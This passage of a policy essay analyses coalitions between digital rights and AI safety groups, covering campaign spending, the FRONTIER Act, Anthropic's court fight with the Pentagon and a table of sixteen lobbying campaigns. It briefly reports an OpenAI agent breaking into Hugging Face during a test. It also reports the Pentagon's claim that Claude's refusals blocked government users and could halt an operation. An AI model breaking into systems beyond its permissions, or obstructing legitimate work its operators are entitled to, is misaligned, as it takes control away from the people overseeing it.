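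The alliance between AI safety and child safety groups still has a drawback. Encode AI and Common Sense Media now work together so often that a digital rights group joining an AI safety coalition can expect to work alongside supporters of age checks. A text limited to state authority or audits of frontier models avoids this problem. The September letter did not quite avoid it, because it listed "additional child chatbot safety requirements" among its further measures.

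### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

The AI industry also tried to change who sat in Congress. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. It planned to spend millions on advertisements against him, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

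The other side also raised money from an AI company. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, set up a network called Public First to support candidates who favour AI regulation, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Carson also runs ARI, which published the September letter. The gift is consistent with Anthropic's stated views, since it has argued for rules on its own industry, including SB 53. But an AI company funding a campaign about audits of AI companies raises the same question as telephone companies' donations to EFF did in 1994, even if the audits are good.

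Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. The industry could count that as a success, and legislators elsewhere would have noticed that writing such a law might hurt them politically. It is unclear how much the advertisements contributed to his defeat, because the field was crowded and the district is among the most expensive places in the country to campaign. Three months later Bores, still an assemblyman, was one of the five individuals who signed the letter to the Senate.

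The November elections went worse for the industry. Democrats won both houses. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* in the newsletter Transformer, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety ones did well, but AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an Annenberg survey from earlier in the year, quoted by Hendrix (2026), 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Support for regulation was evidently broad, but the issue's salience was still low.

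### Before the new Congress

On 19 November, two weeks after the elections, Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaced ceiling preemption with floor preemption. The signatories of the September letter had asked the Senate for floor preemption, and privacy groups had failed to get it in 2022 and 2024. The timing suggests that the election influenced the change at least as much as the letter did, since Trahan would soon be negotiating from the majority. State legislators in Massachusetts had also been pressuring her since the spring.

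Nobody has settled who would decide whether a state law is stronger than a federal floor. Suppose the federal law required a report on every loss of control within three days, and a state required one within a day, but only if someone was hurt. A company could argue in court that the state's rule was weaker because it covered fewer incidents.

The larger difficulty is that a floor removes most of what the companies wanted, because they would have to follow the federal rules as well as any stricter state ones. Obernolte is the Republican whose support made the bill bipartisan. When he introduced it, his office promised "a uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork, but the revised version would not deliver one. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA was not among the organisations that praised even the July version.

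Axios expected in June that if Democrats retook the House, they would probably advance their own framework instead of Trahan's deal with Obernolte. Republicans could still block it under the Senate's sixty-vote rule, and Trump, who has asked for a minimal national standard, could veto it. AI safety advocates are therefore starting a campaign to enact a law, which has to clear every stage of the legislative process. If Congress deadlocks, the state laws will remain. That would suit EPIC and the consumer groups fairly well, but AI safety advocates would go without federal audits and emergency powers, and no state has provided equivalents.

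## Privacy groups and Anthropic against the Pentagon

EFF, CDT and the ACLU did not sign the September letter to the Senate, but in March 2026 all three went to court in support of Anthropic, an AI company that campaigns for AI safety. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human supervision. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then labelled the company a risk to national security. The groups and the company agreed about surveillance, but one argument made on Anthropic's behalf could also help companies fight AI safety laws.

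### From contract to blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

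Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written with AI in mind, so "lawful" was a weak limit. Agencies can already buy personal data through the data broker loophole, and AI can combine it. EFF (2026) gives the example of an agency inferring that someone belongs to a particular mosque because they visited its website, followed its social media accounts and were nearby during services.

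Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

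In early March the Pentagon formally applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March, one in a federal trial court in San Francisco and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

### The Pentagon's argument

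The Pentagon's basic position was that the president and his officials, not suppliers, decide how the military fights. It also had a practical worry, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the D.C. Circuit found that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way overseas. Justice Department lawyers told the San Francisco court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. An officer who relies on such a model can't be sure in advance what it will refuse.

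Thayer (2026) presents the position of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else. Anthropic never disputed its right to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. But these reasons are much weaker grounds for forbidding a contractor to use Claude in work unrelated to the military. Hegseth also threatened to force the company to keep supplying Claude, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that Claude was dangerous.

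### Who filed briefs, and why

Outsiders can advise a court by filing a friend-of-the-court brief. Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*, found that the briefs filed in March overwhelmingly supported Anthropic, for a wide range of reasons:

| Who filed | Main argument | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU and CDT | AI makes surveillance far more intrusive and the law has not kept up, so Anthropic's advocacy matters | Both have campaigned against warrantless surveillance for years |
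| Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), EFF, Cato Institute and two others | Designing a model is protected expression, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its views | Free speech, privacy and limited government |
| Nearly 50 OpenAI and Google employees | The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract, and punishment will stifle debate about AI's risks | Being able to discuss the dangers of their own work |
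| Four technology trade associations | The label turns a dispute over contract terms into a security matter | Their members sell to the government |
| Microsoft | The court should pause the label so that the two sides can negotiate | It is a large military contractor and a partner of Anthropic |
| Access Now and three other rights groups | Neither side deserves support, because the military's use of Claude is itself illegal | Protecting civilians in war |

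The ACLU and CDT had the most direct connection to the surveillance campaign. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) cites the ACLU's own earlier cases, including the one that led to the 2015 ruling against the bulk collection of phone records. The two groups made the routine disclosure that neither party had written or paid for any of their brief.

The employees' brief is the most surprising, because OpenAI had just taken business from which the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic. The employees signed in a personal capacity and endorsed both of Anthropic's limits. The trade associations avoided the question of surveillance. TechNet, announcing their joint brief, complained that the Pentagon was endangering contracting practices its members had relied on for decades.

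Access Now's brief shows that digital rights groups did not all see Anthropic as an ally. Its signatories accused the company and the Pentagon of "already jointly committing war crimes", including through American strikes on Iran. Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented what the signatories objected to, because the military could still use Claude to help choose targets as long as the weapons were not fully autonomous. The surveillance limit also did not protect anyone outside the United States.

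### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that they violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation against Anthropic for criticising the government. According to her order, the government's whole justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after taking two of the three measures. The memo relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after it was installed on a national security system. The government had since retreated from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. The government's remaining argument was that it could not "trust" a company that criticised it in the press.

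Lin also held that Hegseth had gone beyond what the statute allowed and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. But Guariglia (2026) acknowledges in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin did not decide the broadest argument from EFF and its partners, that a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

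The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judges took seriously the possibility that a constrained model could shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law's definition of a supply chain risk does not include "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

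The two courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about motive. Lin had strong evidence in the officials' own words, since Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he ordered the ban. The appeals court also had a point, because the quarrel began with a contract, and a buyer can object to a contract term without caring about the seller's politics. The best evidence for Lin's reading is the severity of the punishment, since a buyer who merely disliked the terms would not have needed to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

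The result is a partial ban. The military and its contractors can't use Claude in Pentagon work, but Lin's ruling, which was still in effect in late September, blocks the government-wide ban and the order not to do any business with Anthropic. The government was expected to contest her decision, and in April a free-market foundation's brief (TPAF, 2026) had already listed a related case in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The company argues that the panel's ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in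 three major cases since 2018.

### Could the speech argument defeat safety laws?

The brief that EFF joined in June, cited here as FIRE (2026), argues that an order to remove Claude's safeguards would force Anthropic to express something it does not believe. It reasons that Claude's answers reflect the judgements of the people at Anthropic who chose its training data and wrote the principles it learns to follow, much as a newspaper reflects the judgements of its editors. It also relies on the Supreme Court's holding that a social media company expresses itself when it decides which posts to show.

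But the argument works just as well against an order to add a safeguard. If refusing is expression, a company could object that a law requiring every model to refuse to help with biological weapons compels its speech. The brief quotes a law review article's suggestion that making companies train models on a prescribed set of principles could be compelled speech. A lawyer challenging California's rules on how chatbots behave with children could use that quotation.

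Companies have been making this kind of argument for some time, and the cases that the brief cites show courts dividing over it:

- **Moody v. NetChoice** (2024) is the Supreme Court decision about social media. The justices sent the cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws in question were valid, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered separately whether a choice is still a person's expression once a company hands it to an AI model. One of the two plaintiffs was CCIA, the trade group that wants Congress to override state AI laws and also filed in support of Anthropic.
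- **X Corp. v. Bonta** (2024) concerned a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit blocked those requirements as compelled speech.
- **NetChoice v. Bonta** (2025) concerned California's limits on addictive feeds for minors. The Ninth Circuit left most of the law in force.
- **X.AI v. Bonta** (2026) concerned a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company argued that this too was compelled speech, and a federal judge in Los Angeles declined to suspend the law.

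These outcomes suggest that some AI laws are much more vulnerable to free-speech challenges than others. The speech argument is weakest against a law that requires a company to run a test, because the law regulates what the company does. Requiring a company to publish plain facts is usually safe, because the Supreme Court gives governments more room to compel factual, uncontroversial statements by businesses. Requiring it to publish opinions is riskier, as the X Corp. case shows, and a company might say that its assessment of catastrophic risk is an opinion. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish summaries of these assessments. Its supporters can reply that whether a model gives working instructions for a weapon is a matter of fact.

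Rules that dictate a model's answers, or let officials stop its release, are the most exposed to legal challenge. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would give the government a power over software similar to the export licensing that EFF helped Daniel Bernstein defeat in the 1990s. But the government can win such a case. The June brief cites *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to show that national security does not excuse the government from close scrutiny, yet in that case the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even training and advice. An emergency order against a model that could cause mass casualties might also survive, but a labelling rule for ordinary chatbots would be harder to defend.

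In their June brief, FIRE and its partners did not say how their argument would apply to safety laws, and they probably disagree about this. One signatory, Chamber of Progress, is a coalition of technology companies, and Cato favours free markets, so both might welcome a rule that made AI harder to regulate. EFF's position is more awkward because it opposes compelled labels and age checks on speech grounds but has also spent decades asking governments to make companies protect people's data.

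The ACLU and CDT avoided the problem by arguing more narrowly. The headings of their brief cover the danger of AI surveillance, gaps in the law and the public importance of Anthropic's advocacy, but do not include a claim that Claude's design is speech. Under their argument, the government may not punish a company for criticising it but may still regulate what the company sells. Lin's ruling rests on the same ground, so the alliance won in San Francisco without needing the claim that Claude's design is speech, which is the argument AI safety advocates have most reason to fear.

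### Depending on a company

EFF admitted in its March post that, because Congress has not acted, protecting people's privacy has fallen largely to big technology companies, "something no one wants". Anthropic's refusal protects Americans less than it may appear to, because its limits exist only in the contract. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model and has no technical means of enforcing the limits, so it might never find out if officials broke them.

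One company's refusal cannot keep a capability from the government for long if its competitors will sell it. Hegseth told Anthropic as much in February, when he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Management can also drop a limit from a company's terms at any time, without a vote or a public hearing. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. A statute would bind both the agencies and all their suppliers.

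The groups seem aware of this. The ACLU and CDT called Anthropic's advocacy "laudable" and, in the same press release, asked Congress to close the data broker loophole. The record contains no evidence that either group has softened its demands on AI companies in return for Anthropic's stand. But pressure to do so could grow, because Anthropic now also funds a political network that supports AI regulation, and groups that want stricter rules than Anthropic does will have to oppose a company whose courage they praised in court.

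The trade associations could be a more immediate problem. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the September ruling for leaving contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. If Congress responded with clearer procurement rules, the associations would have what they wanted, but the question of surveillance would remain unresolved.

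### The NSA and cryptography research

A new dispute began in December 2026, and this time the likely allies are harder to predict. The New York Times reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. AI models had begun to find weaknesses that human cryptographers had missed. On 30 November Anthropic published a new attack on certain mathematical problems related to those behind quantum-resistant encryption. A panel of cryptographers found that it did not break the American standards. The companies had also told the government about other, unpublished weaknesses.

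In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

AI safety advocates have long asked companies to hold back dangerous capabilities, and many want the government to be able to halt research, so a pause might appeal to them. Digital rights groups have good reason to distrust this request. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting American systems, so a weakness nobody else knows about is valuable to it. Its history with the Clipper Chip is another reason for distrust. The agency is also asking informally, without a law that limits the pause or lets anyone challenge it.

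But publishing everything at once would be dangerous too, because attackers could use a flaw before anyone had replaced the affected systems. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued that month for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Both camps could support a form of careful disclosure in which companies report flaws privately to the people who maintain the affected systems and publish after a fixed period, but they would have to agree on who sets the period. Digital rights groups are unlikely to let the NSA set it, and Anthropic, which defied the Pentagon over surveillance in February, is now coordinating with the government over what to keep secret.

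## What separated the wins from the losses

Digital rights and AI coalitions won nine of the sixteen campaigns below, counting laws that passed in weakened form as wins. The salience ratings are rough judgements. "High" means large numbers of people contacted legislators or the subject led the news for weeks, and "low" means few people outside the organisations involved were following it. The encryption export campaign counts as enacting because its supporters wanted to change existing rules, though they won through new regulations after their bill failed. The table leaves out Anthropic's lawsuits, which are still in the courts, and the FRONTIER Act, on which Congress has not voted.

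| Campaign | Type | Main opponent | Large firms as allies | Salience | Deadline | Outcome | Split over | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper Chip, 1993–97 | Blocking | FBI, NSA | Yes | Medium | None | Won | Key recovery, which some firms joined | Yes |
| Wiretapping law, 1994 | Blocking | FBI | Until the government agreed to pay them | Low | End of session | Lost, with limits | Compromise, company money | Re-formed later |
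| Encryption exports, 1990s | Enacting | FBI, NSA | Yes | Low | None | Won | Little | Yes |
| SOPA and PIPA, 2010–12 | Blocking | Film and music industries | Yes | High | Senate vote | Won | Little | Organisers only |
| Phone records, 2013–15 | Enacting | NSA, Senate leaders | Yes | High | Sunset | Won | Compromise | Yes |
| Section 702 warrant, since 2013 | Enacting | Intelligence agencies | No | High, then low | Sunsets | Not won | Little | Yes |
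| GDPR, 2012–16 | Enacting | American technology firms | Divided | High after Snowden | None | Won | Little | Yes |
| ePrivacy Regulation, 2017–25 | Enacting | Publishers, telephone companies | No | Low | None | Lost | Little | Yes |
| California privacy act, 2018 | Enacting | Technology firms | No | Medium | Ballot withdrawal date | Won, weakened | Compromise | Partly |
| Federal privacy bills, 2022–24 | Enacting | House leaders of both parties | Few | Low | End of session | Lost | Preemption, civil rights | Partly |
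| AI Act, face recognition | Enacting | National governments | No | Low | None | Mostly lost | Little | Yes |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Enacting | France, Germany, Italy, AI firms | No | Medium | None | Mostly won | The camps worked separately | Never one coalition |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Enacting | AI firms, investors | No | Medium | None | Lost | Little | Mostly |
| SB 53, 2025 | Enacting | Trade groups | Anthropic | Low | None | Won, weakened | Little | Yes |
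| State AI moratorium, 2025 | Blocking | White House, technology firms | No | Medium | Tax bill | Won | Preemption, a year later | Partly |
| EU AI omnibus, 2025–26 | Blocking | European Commission, industry | No | Low | Duties due in August 2026 | Mostly lost | AI safety groups mostly absent | Too early to say |

### Blocking and enacting

Opponents of a bill need to win only once, and research on ordinary lobbying suggests that this is a large advantage. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry et al., 2009) examined 98 issues and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, despite millions of dollars in spending.

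The sixteen campaigns are only weak evidence that blocking campaigns succeed more often than enacting campaigns. Blocking campaigns won three times out of five, and enacting campaigns won six times out of eleven. Counting weakened laws as losses widens the gap, because it leaves enacting campaigns with four wins. But with only five blocking campaigns, one different result would change their success rate by twenty percentage points.

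The blocking campaigns' 60% success rate is also well below the 88% failure rate of a bill that must clear six stages with a 70% chance at each. Selection probably explains most of the difference. Coalitions rarely form against bills that are unlikely to pass, so blocking campaigns mostly face bills with unusually strong backing. PIPA, for example, had 40 co-sponsors. The two blocking campaigns that lost faced leaders who had already decided to pass something.

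A more dependable advantage of blocking a proposal is that partners as different as Republican governors and AI safety groups don't have to agree on legislative text. But a defeated proposal can return, as preemption did within five months.

### Company allies

Support from large firms separated the wins from the losses more clearly than any other factor. All five campaigns with large firms on their side won, compared with three of the nine without them. The two mixed cases also fit this pattern. Businesses were divided over the GDPR, which passed in a strong form, and the telephone companies dropped their objections to the wiretapping law once the government agreed to pay them.

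Company support depends partly on what campaigners ask for. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after Scott Wiener had dropped most of what companies disliked about his earlier bill, SB 1047. If firms join mainly when a demand burdens them little or saves them money, their support may be a sign that the campaign was going to be easy anyway.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, gave the best-known account of such alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws closing bars on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that regulation lasts when it has both a moral and a commercial backer, and that the commercial backer usually cares about the details. His example is the 1977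 Clean Air Act, which made new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because the rule hurt western competitors who sold cleaner coal.

Common Sense Media's ballot measure with OpenAI fits this pattern. The children's group won the principle of protecting minors, but the text appeared to bar class actions. The campaign for a warrant requirement under Section 702 also fits, in a way. It has moral backers on the left and the right but no commercial partner with much at stake, and it has not won a law.

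But Yandle's theory is almost too easy to apply. He himself wrote that once people know it, bootleggers and Baptists "seem to come out of the woodwork". Almost any rule makes somebody money, so finding a bootlegger after a law has passed proves little. The theory is more useful as a warning to read the details that a company asks for.

### Salience

Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, concludes from his research on company takeover rules that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Politicians act on voters' wishes when they think voters are watching. When voters aren't paying attention, companies can settle complicated subjects with officials and expert committees, which often include the companies' own managers. Culpepper calls this quiet politics.

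Seven of the nine campaigns with medium or high salience won, compared with two of the seven with low salience. Both low-salience wins, on encryption exports and SB 53, had company allies. Fourteen of the sixteen campaigns therefore fit the rule that a coalition wins if it has either large firms as allies or a fair amount of public attention, and loses otherwise. The exceptions are SB 1047 and the Section 702 warrant.

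That result makes the rule look better than it is, because it is easy to rate a campaign's salience higher after learning that it won. The rule also does worse outside the table. Millions of people objected to the repeal of net neutrality in 2017, opponents of the EU's Copyright Directive collected a record petition, and California's chatbot bill AB 1064 had popular backing, but all three campaigns lost. With these included, the rule fits fourteen of nineteen cases.

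Public attention also seems to work less well against security agencies than against companies. The Snowden disclosures publicised both the phone records programme and Section 702. Congress ended bulk collection of phone records within two years but has never required a warrant for Section 702 searches. Officials could not show that the phone records had made a concrete difference, whereas they credit Section 702 with much of the intelligence in the president's daily briefing. Public attention weakens corporate lobbying that depends on going unnoticed, but an agency can respond that lives are at stake.

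In Europe, it also matters which institution handles the law. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) collected the positions of more than a thousand organisations and argues that business does worse than citizen groups overall, but can protect itself when there is little conflict or when Parliament's role is small. The ePrivacy Regulation fits this well, since it stalled in the Council after Parliament had approved a strong version, but the AI omnibus doesn't, because Parliament passed it by a wide margin.

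Company allies and public attention may not be separate explanations. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how, after the financial crisis, large British banks stopped defending their common position once it was clear that the government would impose structural reforms. Each bank then lobbied about its own problems. AI companies may behave similarly when they expect some law to pass, which would make a divided industry partly a result of earlier campaigning. In contrast, the paper reports that Swiss companies lost referendums on immigration and executive pay but united to defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small firms. Complaints about a patchwork of state AI laws have a similar appeal.

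### Deadlines and court rulings

Campaigners won their clearest victory over the NSA because of the sunset on Section 215. Section 702's sunsets have led to shorter renewals, some limits on the FBI and a lapse, but no general requirement for a warrant. In California, legislators passed a privacy law in about a week to beat the deadline for withdrawing a ballot initiative.

A deadline generally favours whoever can accept what happens if nobody acts, which is why the same groups that welcome sunset clauses object so strongly to must-pass bills. The EU's AI omnibus is a counterexample. If legislators had done nothing, the high-risk duties would have applied from August 2026, as the digital rights groups wanted. The groups lost anyway because companies could say that the technical standards weren't ready. The default outcome only helps a group if legislators also believe that the country can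 accept it.

Court rulings have had less predictable effects. Daniel Bernstein's case added to the pressure to loosen export controls on encryption. But the 2015 ruling against bulk collection also divided the groups, because some saw less reason to accept a compromise. In Europe, the 2014 court victory against data retention made the ePrivacy campaign harder, because several governments then wanted room for their own retention laws.

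Little in the AI campaigns has worked like a sunset clause so far. The June 2026 draft bill limited preemption to three years, so companies would have had to return to Congress to extend it, but the FRONTIER Act dropped the limit.

### Technical demonstrations

Matt Blaze's 1994 paper on forging Clipper's access field gave others a reason to stop believing officials, who were not persuaded and kept promoting key escrow for another three years. The oversight board's 2014 report similarly weakened the case for collecting phone records.

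Evidence that a policy causes harm has usually achieved less than evidence that it doesn't work. The Federal Communications Commission issued a security ruling after the Salt Typhoon hack but withdrew it ten months later. The warrant amendment failed on a tie vote despite proof that the FBI had searched for information about 19,000 political donors.

AI safety advocates' closest equivalent to Blaze's paper is the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test. It weakened the claim that companies can contain their own models, and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act soon cited it. That September, consumer groups that had never campaigned about extinction signed a letter about the break-in. But OpenAI can reply that it had left safeguards off for the test, and the incident has not yet led to a bill reaching the floor of either chamber.

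### What holds alliances together

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviews several decades of sociological research. Five things help a coalition form: personal ties between the groups, organisations with broad goals and professional staff, compatible beliefs, a political threat or opportunity, and enough money and time. The same things help it last, along with the trust that partners build by working together.

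Coalition partners need to agree more when they work together more closely. One study in the review covers the American campaign for pure food in the late nineteenth century. Western farmers blamed big business in the East, temperance campaigners thought impure food gave people a taste for alcohol, and a consumers' league saw protecting the household as women's duty. They never settled on one argument, and the variety helped to broaden the campaign. A formal anti-war coalition in the Netherlands, by contrast, had trouble mobilising people because its members disagreed about strategy and message.

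The left-right alliance on surveillance resembles the food campaign. The alliance has lasted over a decade, helped by the renewal deadlines, although Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) recommends issue-specific "coalitions of convenience" more for quick mobilisation than for long-term work.

Personal ties matter a great deal. Researchers found that earlier collaborations and the connections of five activists explained which organisations joined Win Without War, a coalition against the invasion of Iraq. The alliance against SOPA began with an email from Aaron Swartz to Patrick Ruffini. Swartz's group, Demand Progress, has since worked on surveillance and sent its AI adviser to the Pro-Human AI meeting in New Orleans. Its lobbying arm signed the September letter to the Senate.

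Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, studied successful and failed attempts to form coalitions around the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. They call these event coalitions because they form around a single protest. The groups needed common interests and a common way of describing the problem, but these were not enough. They also had to gain from pooling their resources, and each had to make believable promises to contribute its share and settle disputes. Van Dyke and Amos distinguish such coalitions from longer-lived ones, in which groups work together repeatedly or set up a formal alliance. Some of the splits in this history did not prevent that longer cooperation.

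Disputes over whether to accept a compromise did the least lasting damage. EFF and EPIC were signing the same letters within eight years of the wiretapping law, and groups that disagreed about the USA FREEDOM Act still campaigned together over Section 702. In both cases the groups wanted the same thing but disagreed about what would happen if the bill failed, and later events can settle that kind of disagreement.

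Preemption is harder because the losses fall on particular people. In 2022, Californians would have given up some of their protections so that others could have more, and nothing later would have made up for the loss. But even that split closed in 2026, when EPIC and EFF both opposed the Republican privacy bill because it offered so little.

Money causes a different kind of trouble, because partners can't tell whether it changed an ally's mind. That makes the ally's promises less believable, as EFF's members felt in 1994 and members of the child safety coalition that OpenAI secretly funded did in 2026. But money can also keep a coalition alive. Van Dyke and Amos cite an alliance of unions and environmentalists in Wisconsin that lasted ten years, largely on the unions' staff and communications, and collapsed after that support declined. AI safety donors could pay for something similar, but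 a poorer partner might have to adapt to them. The Ogoni people of Nigeria, for example, played down their main demand, autonomy, and emphasised pollution to win the support of groups such as Greenpeace.

Disagreements about whose harm counts have been the hardest to resolve. Civil rights groups abandoned the 2024 privacy bill when it lost its section on discrimination, and several of the largest did not sign the September letter, which had no such section. Such a split can also develop after groups have started working together. In the early 1970s, Feminists for Life worked with the National Organization for Women on equal rights and domestic violence. After the Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling, abortion became central to feminism and Feminists for Life struggled to find partners. Age verification could similarly divide EFF and the children's groups if it becomes the main question in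 AI law.

Coalitions also break up when the threat recedes. A large American anti-war coalition dissolved after Democrats won the White House in 2008, because many of its members saw Republican leadership as the problem. The alliance against preemption will face a milder version of this risk in January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress but President Trump remains in office.

### The argument over a mass movement

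Public attention mattered often enough in these campaigns that a large movement looks attractive, and AI safety advocates are debating whether to build one. Until recently, they worked mostly by persuading officials and researchers in private. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with President Biden's executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. President Trump has since revoked the order, and the EU has delayed parts of the Act.

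In September 2025, Anton Leicht argued against building a movement for AI safety in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. One of his objections is that the right policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, would by then have had an unworkable demand, and people who join for one demand tend to see a new one as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction from AI falling. Leicht expects easier causes, such as jobs or hostility to big companies, to take over.

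He also argues that the moratorium failed because senators believed the opposition was genuine, and that they would have discounted it if AI safety donors had organised the callers. He worries that extreme protesters would damage the experts' reputation, and he would rather see narrow organisations that speak for a real constituency, as Encode does for young people.

The history of digital rights campaigns supports Leicht's point about changing demands. Fight for the Future could not turn the SOPA protesters into a standing movement, because later threats looked different each time. The warrant campaign has held together partly because its demand never changed. Leicht's point about authenticity is less convincing, because it also applies to his own alternative. Opponents can trace the funding of a parents' group or a youth group as easily as that of a protest movement.

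Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest, is more hopeful. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an article one of its staff wrote for Waging Nonviolence in June 2025, listed five ingredients of a successful movement: grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. By its account, AI had scattered grievances and no triggering event. According to a forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the group ran a randomised trial in March 2026 to test which grievances might work. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and said how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100. Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* reports that autonomous weapons caused the most concern in the group's research. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*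 (2025) similarly recommends talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, to build support for regulation.

Telling a researcher that one would act is much easier than acting. The trial also does not resolve Leicht's main worry and, if anything, adds to it. Someone alarmed by autonomous weapons will want limits on the army, which would not lead to audits of the most capable models.

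PauseAI, which has campaigned since 2023 for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, is trying the broad approach. Its American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its proposed solutions, which is roughly how the surveillance alliance works. In February 2026 its British branch marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with present harms that wants citizens' assemblies with legal power over AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. The speakers covered extinction, autonomous weapons and Apple's app store prices. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march a great success in bringing together "historically opposed" interests and says the two groups were present in equal numbers. The march was small, and it fits Levi and Murphy's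 definition of an event coalition.

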